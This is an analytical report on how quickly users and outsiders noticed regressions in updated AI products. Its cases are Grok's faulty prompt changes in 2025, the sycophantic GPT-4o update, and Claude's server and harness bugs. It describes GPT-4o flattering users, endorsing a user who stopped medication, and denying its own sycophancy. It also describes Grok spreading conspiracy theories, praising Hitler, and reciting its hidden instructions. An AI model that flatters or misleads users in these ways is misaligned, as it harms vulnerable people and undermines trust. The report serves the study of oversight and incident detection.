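# How quickly, and through which channels, users and outsiders caught regressions in updated AI models

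## What is an update regression, and how is the delay in noticing it measured?

An update regression is a worsening in the behaviour of a deployed AI product, such as a chatbot or coding agent, caused by a change its provider made. Providers keep changing these products after release by retraining the model, rewording its instructions, reconfiguring the servers or rebuilding the application around it. The word "regression" comes from software engineering, where, as *You've Changed* (2025) explains, developers run regression tests to check that a change has not broken features that already worked. Language models are harder to test this way because they can answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer proves little and testers need large samples to detect a shift.

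Users have more than once noticed a regression in a well-known product before its provider did. The delay in noticing has several possible values, depending on which events mark its start and end.

### The parts of a deployed AI product

A ChatGPT reply comes from several parts, and the provider can change one without changing the others, even though the user seems to be dealing with a single model.

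The model itself consists of weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Providers usually change the weights through post-training, which follows the first large-scale training on text and shapes how the model answers. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, was a change of this kind. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of truth or their own interests. Providers also place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation, and they can rewrite it without any training. Faulty system prompts caused the 2025 problems with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

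A regression can also come from the serving layer, the hardware and software that run the weights and send each request to a machine. Identical weights can give worse answers on a badly configured server. In August and September 2025, three separate infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Anthropic's Claude models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic was running the service across three hardware platforms at the time.

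The outermost part is the harness, the software around a model that feeds it context, runs its tools and sets its defaults. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes it as scaffolding that turns a model into a working agent. It matters most for coding agents, which read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, described the company's coding agent as "Codex = Model + Harness + Surfaces" (quoted in Willison, 2026), where a surface is whatever the user types into. A harness can develop faults while the model stays the same. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* said the problem did not affect the API, which other companies' programs use to call the model directly. Two customers using a model of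 the same name could therefore get work of different quality.

Users cannot see what caused a change in behaviour. If a coding agent starts forgetting what it decided ten minutes ago, the cause could be retraining, a new line in the system prompt or a faulty server. In one of the Claude Code faults, the harness kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour. In all these cases users would naturally complain that the model got worse, and they can be right about the behaviour even when the model is not the cause.

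Product names are little help in identifying updates, because a name often stays the same while the product changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides the possible changes into a model layer, a system layer (prompts, safety filters, routing, limits on computing per answer) and a surface layer, and calls a change silent when it materially affects behaviour and the provider does not disclose it. Its clearest example of an unchanged name is "deepseek-chat", an API identifier from the Chinese company DeepSeek that pointed to a succession of different models across ten documented releases in nineteen months, although DeepSeek did keep public release notes. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) reported that OpenAI had updated gpt-3.5-turbo twice by November 2023 in ways that developers building on it could not see.

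### What counts as a regression

An update can raise a model's average score while making it worse than the previous version at some tasks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes research on these "negative flips". A customer may therefore be right that an update broke their workflow even when the provider is right that the average improved. If every negative flip counted as a regression, almost every update would be a regression for somebody. The term is useful only when the decline is broad or severe enough that many people run into it, and where to draw that line is a matter of judgment.

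The definition also requires an identified cause. If many users complain for weeks but nobody identifies a change that would explain their complaints, the case is only a suspected regression.

Disliking a new model is different from noticing a regression. When a company releases a model under a new name and many customers prefer the old one, they are comparing two products and know what changed and on what day, so there is nothing to detect. They may still have good grounds for anger, especially if the company withdraws the old model.

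Deliberate trade-offs are harder to classify. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and in the company's own tests medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much less waiting. A notice inside the product explained the decision. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and on 7 April Anthropic went back to high, later calling the change "the wrong tradeoff". The change had worked as intended, but the company took nearly five weeks to accept that its customers would rather wait. Anthropic lists the episode beside two unintended faults, and a user who had dismissed the notice would have experienced all three as the same decline. Still, the delay is the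 time a company took to reverse a decision, and it should be recorded separately from the time needed to find a bug.

### What a fault must get past first

A regression that reaches the public has passed whatever checks its provider applied. Four kinds of check come up repeatedly. In an offline evaluation, the provider runs a model on a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics or coding problems, before release and treats the results as a stand-in for usefulness. In expert testing by hand, experienced staff talk with the candidate model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI calls these tests "vibe checks" internally, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In an A/B test, the provider gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of everyone else. In staff use, known in the industry as dogfooding, employees do their own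 work with the product and report what goes wrong.

### Six dates

Engineers who run large online services have measured this sort of delay for years. In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* (SRE stands for site reliability engineering), Martin Check, a reliability manager at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, divides an outage into the time to detect it, the time to get the right engineer working on it and the time to fix it. The count starts when customers first feel the effect, even if the company's monitoring registers nothing. GitLab (2023), which sells tools to software developers, recommends recording five timestamps, the first two being when the product is first affected and when the problem is detected.

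Those schemes are for people inside a company, who can check their own logs. Outsiders have to reconstruct an AI regression from public evidence, relying mainly on six dates. The right-hand column below gives an invented case, in which a faulty change to a coding agent's harness makes the agent lose track of instructions during long sessions.

| Date | What it marks | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
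| Change goes live | The provider puts the faulty version in front of users | 1 June |
| First public report | The earliest dated public complaint that describes the fault | 3 June |
| Investigation starts | The provider's staff begin looking for a cause | 10 June |
| Acknowledgement | The provider first states publicly that it knows of the reports or that a fault exists | 6 July |
| Fix | The provider repairs the fault, or carries out a rollback by restoring the earlier version | 8 July |
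| Published explanation | The provider publishes a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, when and why | 20 July |

Detection latency is the time from when a faulty change goes live to when somebody notices it, so the figure is meaningful only if it is clear who noticed. On these dates, a customer can truthfully say that users detected the fault in two days, and a journalist that the company took five weeks, counting from 1 June to the day it confirmed anything. An employee might object that engineers were working on it after nine days. For someone who depended on the tool, the number that mattered was probably the thirty-seven days between the change and its repair.

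Real cases are messier than the table because many changes go live in stages. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on the company's status page, reports that a Claude fault beginning on 5 August 2025 affected a small percentage of requests to one model, and that its impact grew from 29 August. A delay measured from 5 August partly reflects how few people the bug could have affected at the start. Fixes come in stages too. OpenAI softened the sycophantic GPT-4o by editing the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then began a rollback on Monday that took about another day. It also published two explanations, first a brief one in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then a longer one on 2 May. Comparisons between cases have to use the same stage in each.

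### Why the measurements are rough

The start date is the least reliable part of the measurement, because outsiders usually learn it only if the provider discloses it. Eight of the nine model companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish release notes, but the notes cover launches and prices far more consistently than changes in the behaviour of existing products. None of the seven that run both an API and a public chatbot says which dated version of its model the chatbot uses. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update beforehand, since it expected the effect to be subtle. In the Claude case, the dates of 5 and 26 August for two of the bugs come from Anthropic's notice of 9 September. Without that notice, outsiders could not have known whether a complaint from mid-August came during the fault or was unrelated to it.

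A partial substitute exists for APIs. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, after giving every possible token a probability, and some providers will return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used these numbers to detect changes in models. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, and asked for one token back. The returned numbers vary slightly between requests even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over 24 readings, compared each average with that of the next 24, and flagged a change only when the gap was both large in itself and at least twelve standard deviations above the endpoint's recent norm.

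They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. They had earlier asked four providers about previous suspicions. Two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The findings are good evidence that undisclosed changes are common in one part of the market, but much weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Claude as most people use them. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The method works only where a provider returns the probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services. It cannot distinguish a new model from a new server, or a change for the worse from a harmless one. A test that queries the API directly would also miss a bug confined to a harness, such as the one that made Claude Code forgetful.

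The earliest report a researcher can find may be later than the moment a user first noticed a regression, because people delete posts, accounts disappear, and some users complain only through a feedback button, where only the company can read it. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) followed a large sample of posts on X, then called Twitter, and found that nearly one in five were no longer publicly visible within months. A researcher can also date the first report too early, because people complain about chatbots so often that a determined search will find a complaint from just after almost any date. In March 2026 Anthropic had difficulty telling the early reports about Claude Code from the normal variation in user feedback, even though it had far more data than any outsider. A complaint should therefore count as the first report only if it describes the particular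 fault.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a public incident database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm and must recognise it as an AI failure. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then collect the report, and the report must fit its definitions. Biases at each stage multiply. A shocking answer that goes viral in English and draws a company statement passes easily, while slow, diffuse harm mostly drops out. Companies hold fuller records of their own failures, but outsiders cannot analyse a database that a developer keeps private, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out.

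Missing cases bias estimates of detection delay in both directions. A fault that nobody has noticed has no detection delay yet, and leaving such faults out makes detection look faster than it is. Faults that a company's own monitoring caught and repaired within the hour are mostly missing too, which makes detection look slower and makes it look as if users find most faults. The second effect may be large. At Azure, according to the O'Reilly chapter, detection took ten times as long when customers found an outage as when monitoring did, and regressions that become public are very often ones that customers found. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is bigger.

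Averages are of little use with so few cases. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, used simulations to show that mean times to recovery or mitigation are a poor basis for judging trends even in ordinary production incidents, which are much more numerous. The public record also omits faults that providers caught before release. A company that stopped nine bad updates out of ten and a company that stopped none could each have one publicly known regression, so the known cases can show how a check failed but not how often.

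## How quickly were the faulty Grok updates noticed?

Grok does much of its work in public on X, where a user types "@grok" in a post, usually a reply to somebody else, and the bot answers in the same thread. xAI gave it faulty instructions for those answers in February, May and July 2025. Clock times for both the change and the first public report are available only for May, when the report came about seven hours after the change.

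### February: an instruction that users could read

Soon after Grok 3 came out in February 2025, it put Donald Trump first when users asked who deserved the death penalty, and xAI added a line to the prompt to keep it off the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). In various conversations, it also called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation on X.

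On 23 February a tester who posts as Wyatt Walls published a line from the instructions that Grok receives along with its search results: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (reproduced in Latin Times, 2025). Finding the line took no technical skill, because Grok would recite its instructions to anyone who asked. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) examined, a user asked Grok to name the biggest disinformation spreader on X and to show the instructions behind its answer. Grok replied that it lacked the data to give a definite answer, but called Musk "a notable contender". A reader who saw only that reply would probably not have suspected a fault.

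xAI never said when the instruction went live, so the detection latency has no exact value. Grok 3 had been out for about a week at most, and on 22 February The Decoder was still describing a bot that named Musk freely, which suggests a delay of a day or two. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change on the day Walls posted it. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quoted his explanation that an employee had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. Reviewers had apparently also missed it before a larger update. Babuschkin presented the episode as proof that open prompts work. The Decoder noted that the same prompt ordered Grok never to display it.

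A later shift in the same answers came with no such obvious sign. In early March, Euronews found that Grok readily named Musk. On 13 April, The Decoder reported that Grok 2 and Grok 3 both called the question inconclusive, however the reporter phrased it. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The answers could have changed at any point in those six weeks, and since nobody has identified a cause, this is only a suspected regression.

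### May: seven hours

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it would, in xAI's words, "provide a specific response on a political topic". (xAI wrote "PST", but California was on daylight time, so the change came an hour later if "PST" was meant literally.) The bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, under posts about baseball salaries, cartoons and dogs. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then, without a transition, began discussing farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer".

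The earliest report with a known time came from Aric Toler, a visual investigations journalist at the New York Times. He had been reading the page that collects Grok's replies and posted four screenshots of nearly identical answers, as VentureBeat described the same day. X encodes the posting time in each post's identifier, and the identifier of Toler's post, which Hip-Hop Wired reproduced, corresponds to 10:29 a.m. Pacific, seven and a quarter hours after the change. The people who received those replies must have seen them earlier, and most Americans were asleep for part of the interval.

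xAI's date is probably right, though two accounts hint at an earlier start. Nolan and Smith (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* that users had noticed the pattern "over the last few days". The Daily Beast cited an NBC News review of several days of Grok's posts, which found more than twenty irrelevant mentions of the subject, but these may have clustered at the end of that period. There is also some evidence against an earlier start. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, Grok was still correcting Musk on 13 May, when he shared a video of roadside crosses said to mark murdered white farmers and Grok told users that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race.

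Outsiders then tested Grok themselves. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave it a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got the South Africa answer. CNBC reproduced the behaviour from several accounts. Gizmodo found that Grok still answered some questions normally.

Outsiders also worked out the cause before xAI commented. Chatbot answers normally vary, so Golbeck inferred from the near-identical wording that someone had "hard-coded" the response, she told the Associated Press in a story carried by Newsday (2025). The investor Paul Graham thought it looked like a recently applied patch. Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media suspected the system prompt, the quickest thing to change if side effects don't matter. Grok's replies to users stated that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide claim as real, but chatbots often make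 up explanations, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* rightly warned against trusting Grok's account.

The replies stopped within a few hours, and most had been deleted by Wednesday afternoon. xAI made no statement until 6:08 p.m. Pacific on Thursday, going by the post's identifier, about 39 hours after the change and more than a day after the fix. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification", and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company conceded the change had circumvented its code review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, block unreviewed edits and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

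The statement did not name the person responsible. Gizmodo found its wording odd for describing something an employee had done and speculated that Musk himself might have been behind the change, but conceded that it had no proof. For the question of delay, who made the edit matters less than that it skipped the review that should have stopped it.

Another fault surfaced that week but drew less attention. Asked about the Holocaust, Grok said it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jewish dead. The post's ID dates it to about 7 a.m. Pacific on 15 May, after the South African replies had largely stopped, and Rolling Stone reported it on 16 May. Grok's account blamed a programming error. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested the doubt might be a side effect of the same tampering, since Grok had reportedly been instructed to distrust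 mainstream narratives. If so, the repair was incomplete on the morning of 15 May.

### July: two changes and two clocks

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Over the holiday weekend the company rewrote Grok's prompt, which it now published. The new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dated the update to Sunday 6 July. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI-education nonprofit CivAI, dated it to Monday, and eWeek reported several updates between Sunday and Tuesday. The Verge wrote about the new wording on Monday.

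By then Grok's answers had shifted. Fast Company (2025) reported that on Saturday Grok told one user about "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity" in Hollywood films and, when another user pressed it to name the group responsible, pointed to "Jewish executives". In June it had called claims of Jewish control of the media antisemitic. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) collected similar complaints on Tuesday morning, along with Hansen's diagnosis that the new prompt was responsible.

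Grok posted far worse replies that same Tuesday, 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had gloated over children killed in the Texas floods, and Grok remarked on the surname with a phrase from an antisemitic meme, "every damn time". When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's account first promised to remove the posts at about 7 p.m. Eastern.

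xAI's full explanation arrived on the night of 11 July and used a different starting point. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced the behaviour to a code change made upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific on Monday 7 July. The change appended a set of old, discarded instructions to the bot's prompt, and it stayed live for 16 hours. The delay therefore depends on which change starts the clock.

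| Event | Pacific time | After the weekend instruction (taken as 6 July) | After the code change (7 July, 11 p.m.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Indian outlet NewsX reports the "Jewish execs" reply | 6 July, 7:56 p.m. | Same day | 27 hours before it |
| Fortune reports the rightward tilt | 8 July, 7:53 a.m. | 2 days | 9 hours |
| xAI disables the bot on X | 8 July, 3:13 p.m. | 2 days | 16 hours |
| Grok's account acknowledges the posts | 8 July, about 4 p.m. | 2 days | 17 hours |
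| xAI publishes its explanation | Night of 11 July | 5 days | 4 days |

It is unclear whether xAI's staff or its users caught the Hitler posts. In its explanation, xAI said it "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. In its statement that evening, the company described action taken "since being made aware of the content" and credited the "millions of users on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). It also thanked users for their feedback in its later apology. If staff saw the problem in the morning, they left the bot running for at least three more hours.

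### Doubts about xAI's account of July

Amin's (2025) NewsX report, *Did You Try 'Improved' Grok?*, appeared 27 hours before the code change, so the change cannot have caused the "Jewish execs" reply. According to The Decoder, The New York Times ran the same questions through successive versions of the published prompt and found that by 11 July, after the faulty code had been removed, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. This shift looks like the intended effect of the edits.

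On 9 July, Musk blamed Grok's behavior on its being "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. KnowTechie reported that the historian Angus Johnston disputed this, citing cases in which Grok had started the hateful exchange without provocation.

xAI did have more than assertion behind its account. It ran ablations, meaning that it altered or removed parts of the instructions and watched how the behaviour changed. It singled out three lines, which praised bluntness towards the politically correct, called for matching the tone of the post and asked for replies that were engaging and human. Together, it said, these made Grok echo whatever was already in a thread, hate speech included. That would explain why the bot deteriorated so sharply on 8 July, the day to which the reports of Hitler praise belong.

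Both changes probably contributed, with the weekend instruction tilting the answers and the old lines making the bot follow the most extreme people in a conversation. Outsiders can hardly separate the two effects, because xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction on the same Tuesday that it shut the bot down. NPR, reporting before xAI published its explanation, blamed only the weekend instruction.

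On 9 July xAI moved users to a new model, Grok 4, which had new faults. Asked for its surname, it searched the web, found viral jokes about the previous day's scandal and answered "MechaHitler". Asked "What do you think?", it looked up what Musk thought. xAI had changed the prompt by 15 July, six days after the launch, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2025). These were faults of a new model more than of an update to an old one, though the surname answer resulted directly from the earlier failure.

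### What xAI said about its testing

In its July explanation, preserved on the Dutch-language site *Groks instructies*, xAI also described the checks a release was supposed to pass. The company said it first tests a new underlying model for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". It then connects the model to the bot and tests the whole system end to end, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. This stage covers the bot's special system prompt and tests it against the range of personas found on X. After release, technical staff monitor the replies, with help from user feedback.

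In principle, the second stage is the right test for a bot that starts echoing extremists. But the testing sequence begins with a new model, and the July fault was in code that xAI described as independent of the model. The company did not say whether that code change went through any of these tests. In May, the prompt edit bypassed the review process.

Fourteen senators and two members of the House questioned xAI's testing in a letter of 21 July, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025). They asked what testing xAI completes before it updates Grok, whether any of that testing covers antisemitism, and whether the company had followed a different procedure for the updates of 14 May and 4 July. They also asked whether there had been warning signs before either release and, if so, why xAI had gone ahead. They set a deadline of 11 August. They dated the July failure from Musk's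 announcement on the 4th, not from the code change.

xAI published little that would let an outsider check its claims. It released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on tests and dangers that leading laboratories usually issue with a new model, and it gave no details of the internal evaluations it claimed to have run, Fortune (2025) reported. In its risk framework of 20 August, xAI (2025) cited Grok's availability for "public interaction and scrutiny" on X as an example of evaluation in real-world conditions. The people who caught the earlier faults had thus become part of the official safety argument.

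### Why it took hours

Usually only the user sees a chatbot's faulty answer, but Grok answers publicly on X. Of the 169,137 prompts in *Asking Grok* (2026), 79.8% were replies in existing threads, where other people were already reading. The median reply from Grok drew only 44 impressions and no likes, but Grok gave many answers. *Fact-check?* (2026) took a 10% sample of posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok to check something with phrases such as "is this true". The sample held about 48,000 posts, which implies some 8,000 a day for those phrases alone. The figures postdate the 2025 episodes, but they show how many chances people have to notice a fault. X also gathers Grok's replies on one page, so Toler could see the pattern without asking Grok anything.

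The content of the faulty replies mattered as much as the fact that they were public. A question about HBO should not lead to an answer about South African farm murders, and anyone could see that from one screenshot without knowing how Grok had behaved before. A gradual decline in answer quality can't be shown in a single screenshot. Grok's less obvious faults took longer to come out, even though its replies were just as public. The Holocaust remark stood out less because it was on topic, and the April shift came to light because a journalist repeated an old question.

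Anyone with an account, including many reporters, could also check the claim within minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1072* (2025) lists 22 press reports on the May episode and 34 on the Hitler posts. Screenshots preserved deleted replies, but only those that somebody had thought worth saving. An earlier complaint about a reply that has since disappeared would be hard to find now, so seven hours is best read as the most time outsiders could have taken in May.

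## How did the sycophantic GPT-4o update get released, and who caught it?

Users quickly caught the April 2025 update to GPT-4o by posting screenshots of their own conversations. ChatGPT answers people in private, so outsiders could not watch its faulty replies accumulate on a public page, as a journalist did with Grok a few weeks later. Some of the staff who tried the new model before its release had already thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in its A/B test liked it.

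### From rollout to rollback

| Day (2025) | Users and press | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | – | The rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | A user on X complains of "yes-man" answers | The rollout finishes; the chief executive, Sam Altman, announces the update and, replying to the complaint, promises a fix |
| Saturday 26 April | Complaints spread on X and Reddit | Staff monitor usage and feedback |
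| Sunday 27 April | An X user calls the update the most misaligned model yet | Altman calls the model's personality annoying; staff change the system prompt late at night |
| Monday 28 April | Press reports describe replies that endorse delusions | The rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | – | The rollback reaches free users, with paying users to follow; OpenAI publishes its first explanation |
| Friday 2 May | – | OpenAI publishes its second explanation |

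Altman announced the update on X, writing that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The post drew more than 3.3 million views in three days, according to Know Your Meme (2025). In the official release note, quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*, OpenAI promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics and "subtle changes" that would make the answers more proactive. Nothing in the note suggested more flattery. OpenAI later admitted that its release notes had included too little information about the changes.

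Altman first acknowledged the problem on the same Friday. A user had written that the model was "feeling very yes-man like lately", and he replied "yeah it glazes too much" (slang for praising someone excessively) and promised to fix it. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) dates the exchange to 25 April, about a day after the rollout began. The complaint may have been partly about the previous model, since the user wrote "lately" and the update had finished reaching users only that day.

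Many more complaints followed over the weekend. In *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user listed some of the highest-ranked Reddit posts of the previous twelve hours. One was titled "Is ChatGPT love bombing me?", and in another title, a user reported that the new model had accepted them as a prophet sent by God in fewer than six messages. One participant in the thread urged OpenAI to fix the model by Monday morning, warning that users might otherwise bond with it and become depressed when the company took it away. Another disagreed with the complaints, finding GPT-4o much the same as before, only chattier.

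Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reproduced a Sunday post calling the update "the most misaligned model released to date by anyone", with a screenshot credited to a Reddit user, Trevor050. VentureBeat (2025) named Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours during its November 2023 boardroom crisis, and Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, among those spreading the warnings.

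According to OpenAI, staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as they had expected. But Altman had already agreed with the main complaint on Friday, though he may have been speaking loosely or about an older problem. Either way, about two days passed between his promise and the first repair.

Asking ChatGPT about the fault did not help users. When BGR's reporter asked, ChatGPT at first denied it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) reports that when another user observed that the chatbot had become sycophantic, it replied that noticing this showed unusual self-awareness. In the forum thread, someone pasted in long ChatGPT answers that attributed the reply about the prophet to improved "contextual sensitivity", and other participants told them to stop spamming.

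### What the new model praised

Many of the screenshots were jokes. ChatGPT told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled English, and ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145. When a user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats, ChatGPT replied that this was not wrong, only a matter of priorities.

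Other replies could have hurt someone. On 28 April the X account @AISafetyMemes posted ChatGPT's reply to a prompt written as if by someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing the family had made radio signals come through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the writer on taking control of their life and said it was proud of them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) reported a similar reply, beginning "I am so proud of you", to a Reddit user who told the chatbot about giving up medication. BBC News also covered the Reddit user's screenshot, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). The Ukrainian outlet Babel quoted a reply telling a person who felt like a god and a prophet that they were "entering into something grand".

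The disordered-eating example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells was published by Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder described welcoming hunger and dizziness and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating both, and it provided them.

The evidence is weaker for the widely repeated charge that the model endorsed terrorism. The X account @IndieQuickTake posted screenshots of a conversation that ended in what the account described as "an open endorsement for engaging in terrorism". VentureBeat quoted that description but not the model's reply. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, says only that the model "allegedly" supported terrorist plans.

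Several of these prompts were staged. A Wall Street Journal article from February 2026, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes users on X and Reddit baiting the chatbot into ridiculous answers. A staged prompt is still a fair test of what the model would have told someone sincere, but it doesn't show how often such conversations happened. A screenshot also leaves out the earlier conversation and whatever ChatGPT had stored in its memory about the user. Replies varied, too. When The Star's writer asked whether they were one of the smartest and most interesting people alive, ChatGPT answered warmly but stopped short of yes, possibly because the first fix had already gone out.

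In its second explanation, OpenAI conceded that the update had gone beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health. How many people received such replies is unknown, and OpenAI was badly placed to find out. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the company's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

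### How the training produced flattery

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it in May 2024. According to the company, engineers build each update by testing many small adjustments to the training separately, combining the promising ones in a single model, and evaluating that model for release.

Post-training has two main stages. First, the model learns from a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave) and whether users like it. The model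 learns to maximise the combination, so the weight of each signal matters as much as its content.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal can be useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

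Changes that look harmless one at a time can do this together. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan and the model writes two answers, one candid and one flattering. The primary signal scores the candid answer higher, and the feedback signal scores the flattering one higher.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score from the feedback signal | 0.50 | 0.90 |
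| Total with weights of 75% and 25% | 0.725 | 0.60 |
| Total with weights of 50% and 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If two proposed changes each move a quarter of the total weight from the primary signal to user approval, an engineer who tests either one alone gets the result in the third row, where the candid answer still wins comfortably. With both in place, the weights are equal and training starts to favour flattery. Real training is much more complicated. OpenAI has not published its weights or how it combines scores, and two of the April changes, memory and fresher data, may not have involved reward signals at all.

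The company called this its "early assessment" and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one by one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that teams examined the update's components and found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users much the same, writing that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in using their feedback. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI released only high-level summaries and did not arrange an independent check of them, so the diagnosis is plausible but depends on the company's own account.

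For about a day, OpenAI staff attributed the problem to the system prompt. On Monday 28 April, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, wrote on X that it had launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. The prompt may well have made matters worse, but OpenAI later blamed the training, which better fits its decision to replace the whole model after changing the prompt. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, said that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights, so prompting alone cannot easily undo it (The Decoder, 2025).

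OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on user approval before the April update added another signal of that kind. According to the Journal, researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices, and people inside the company credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's first explanation described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of teaching its models.

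### What each check returned

The update went through OpenAI's full set of checks, and most results were good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH internally, stood out in the A/B tests.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those meant to test behaviour, "generally looked good". Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered misuse by malicious users and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A model that praised a sincere user's bad idea could pass these evaluations. OpenAI also tested for problems such as hallucination and deception, but it had used those tests more to track progress than to block launches.

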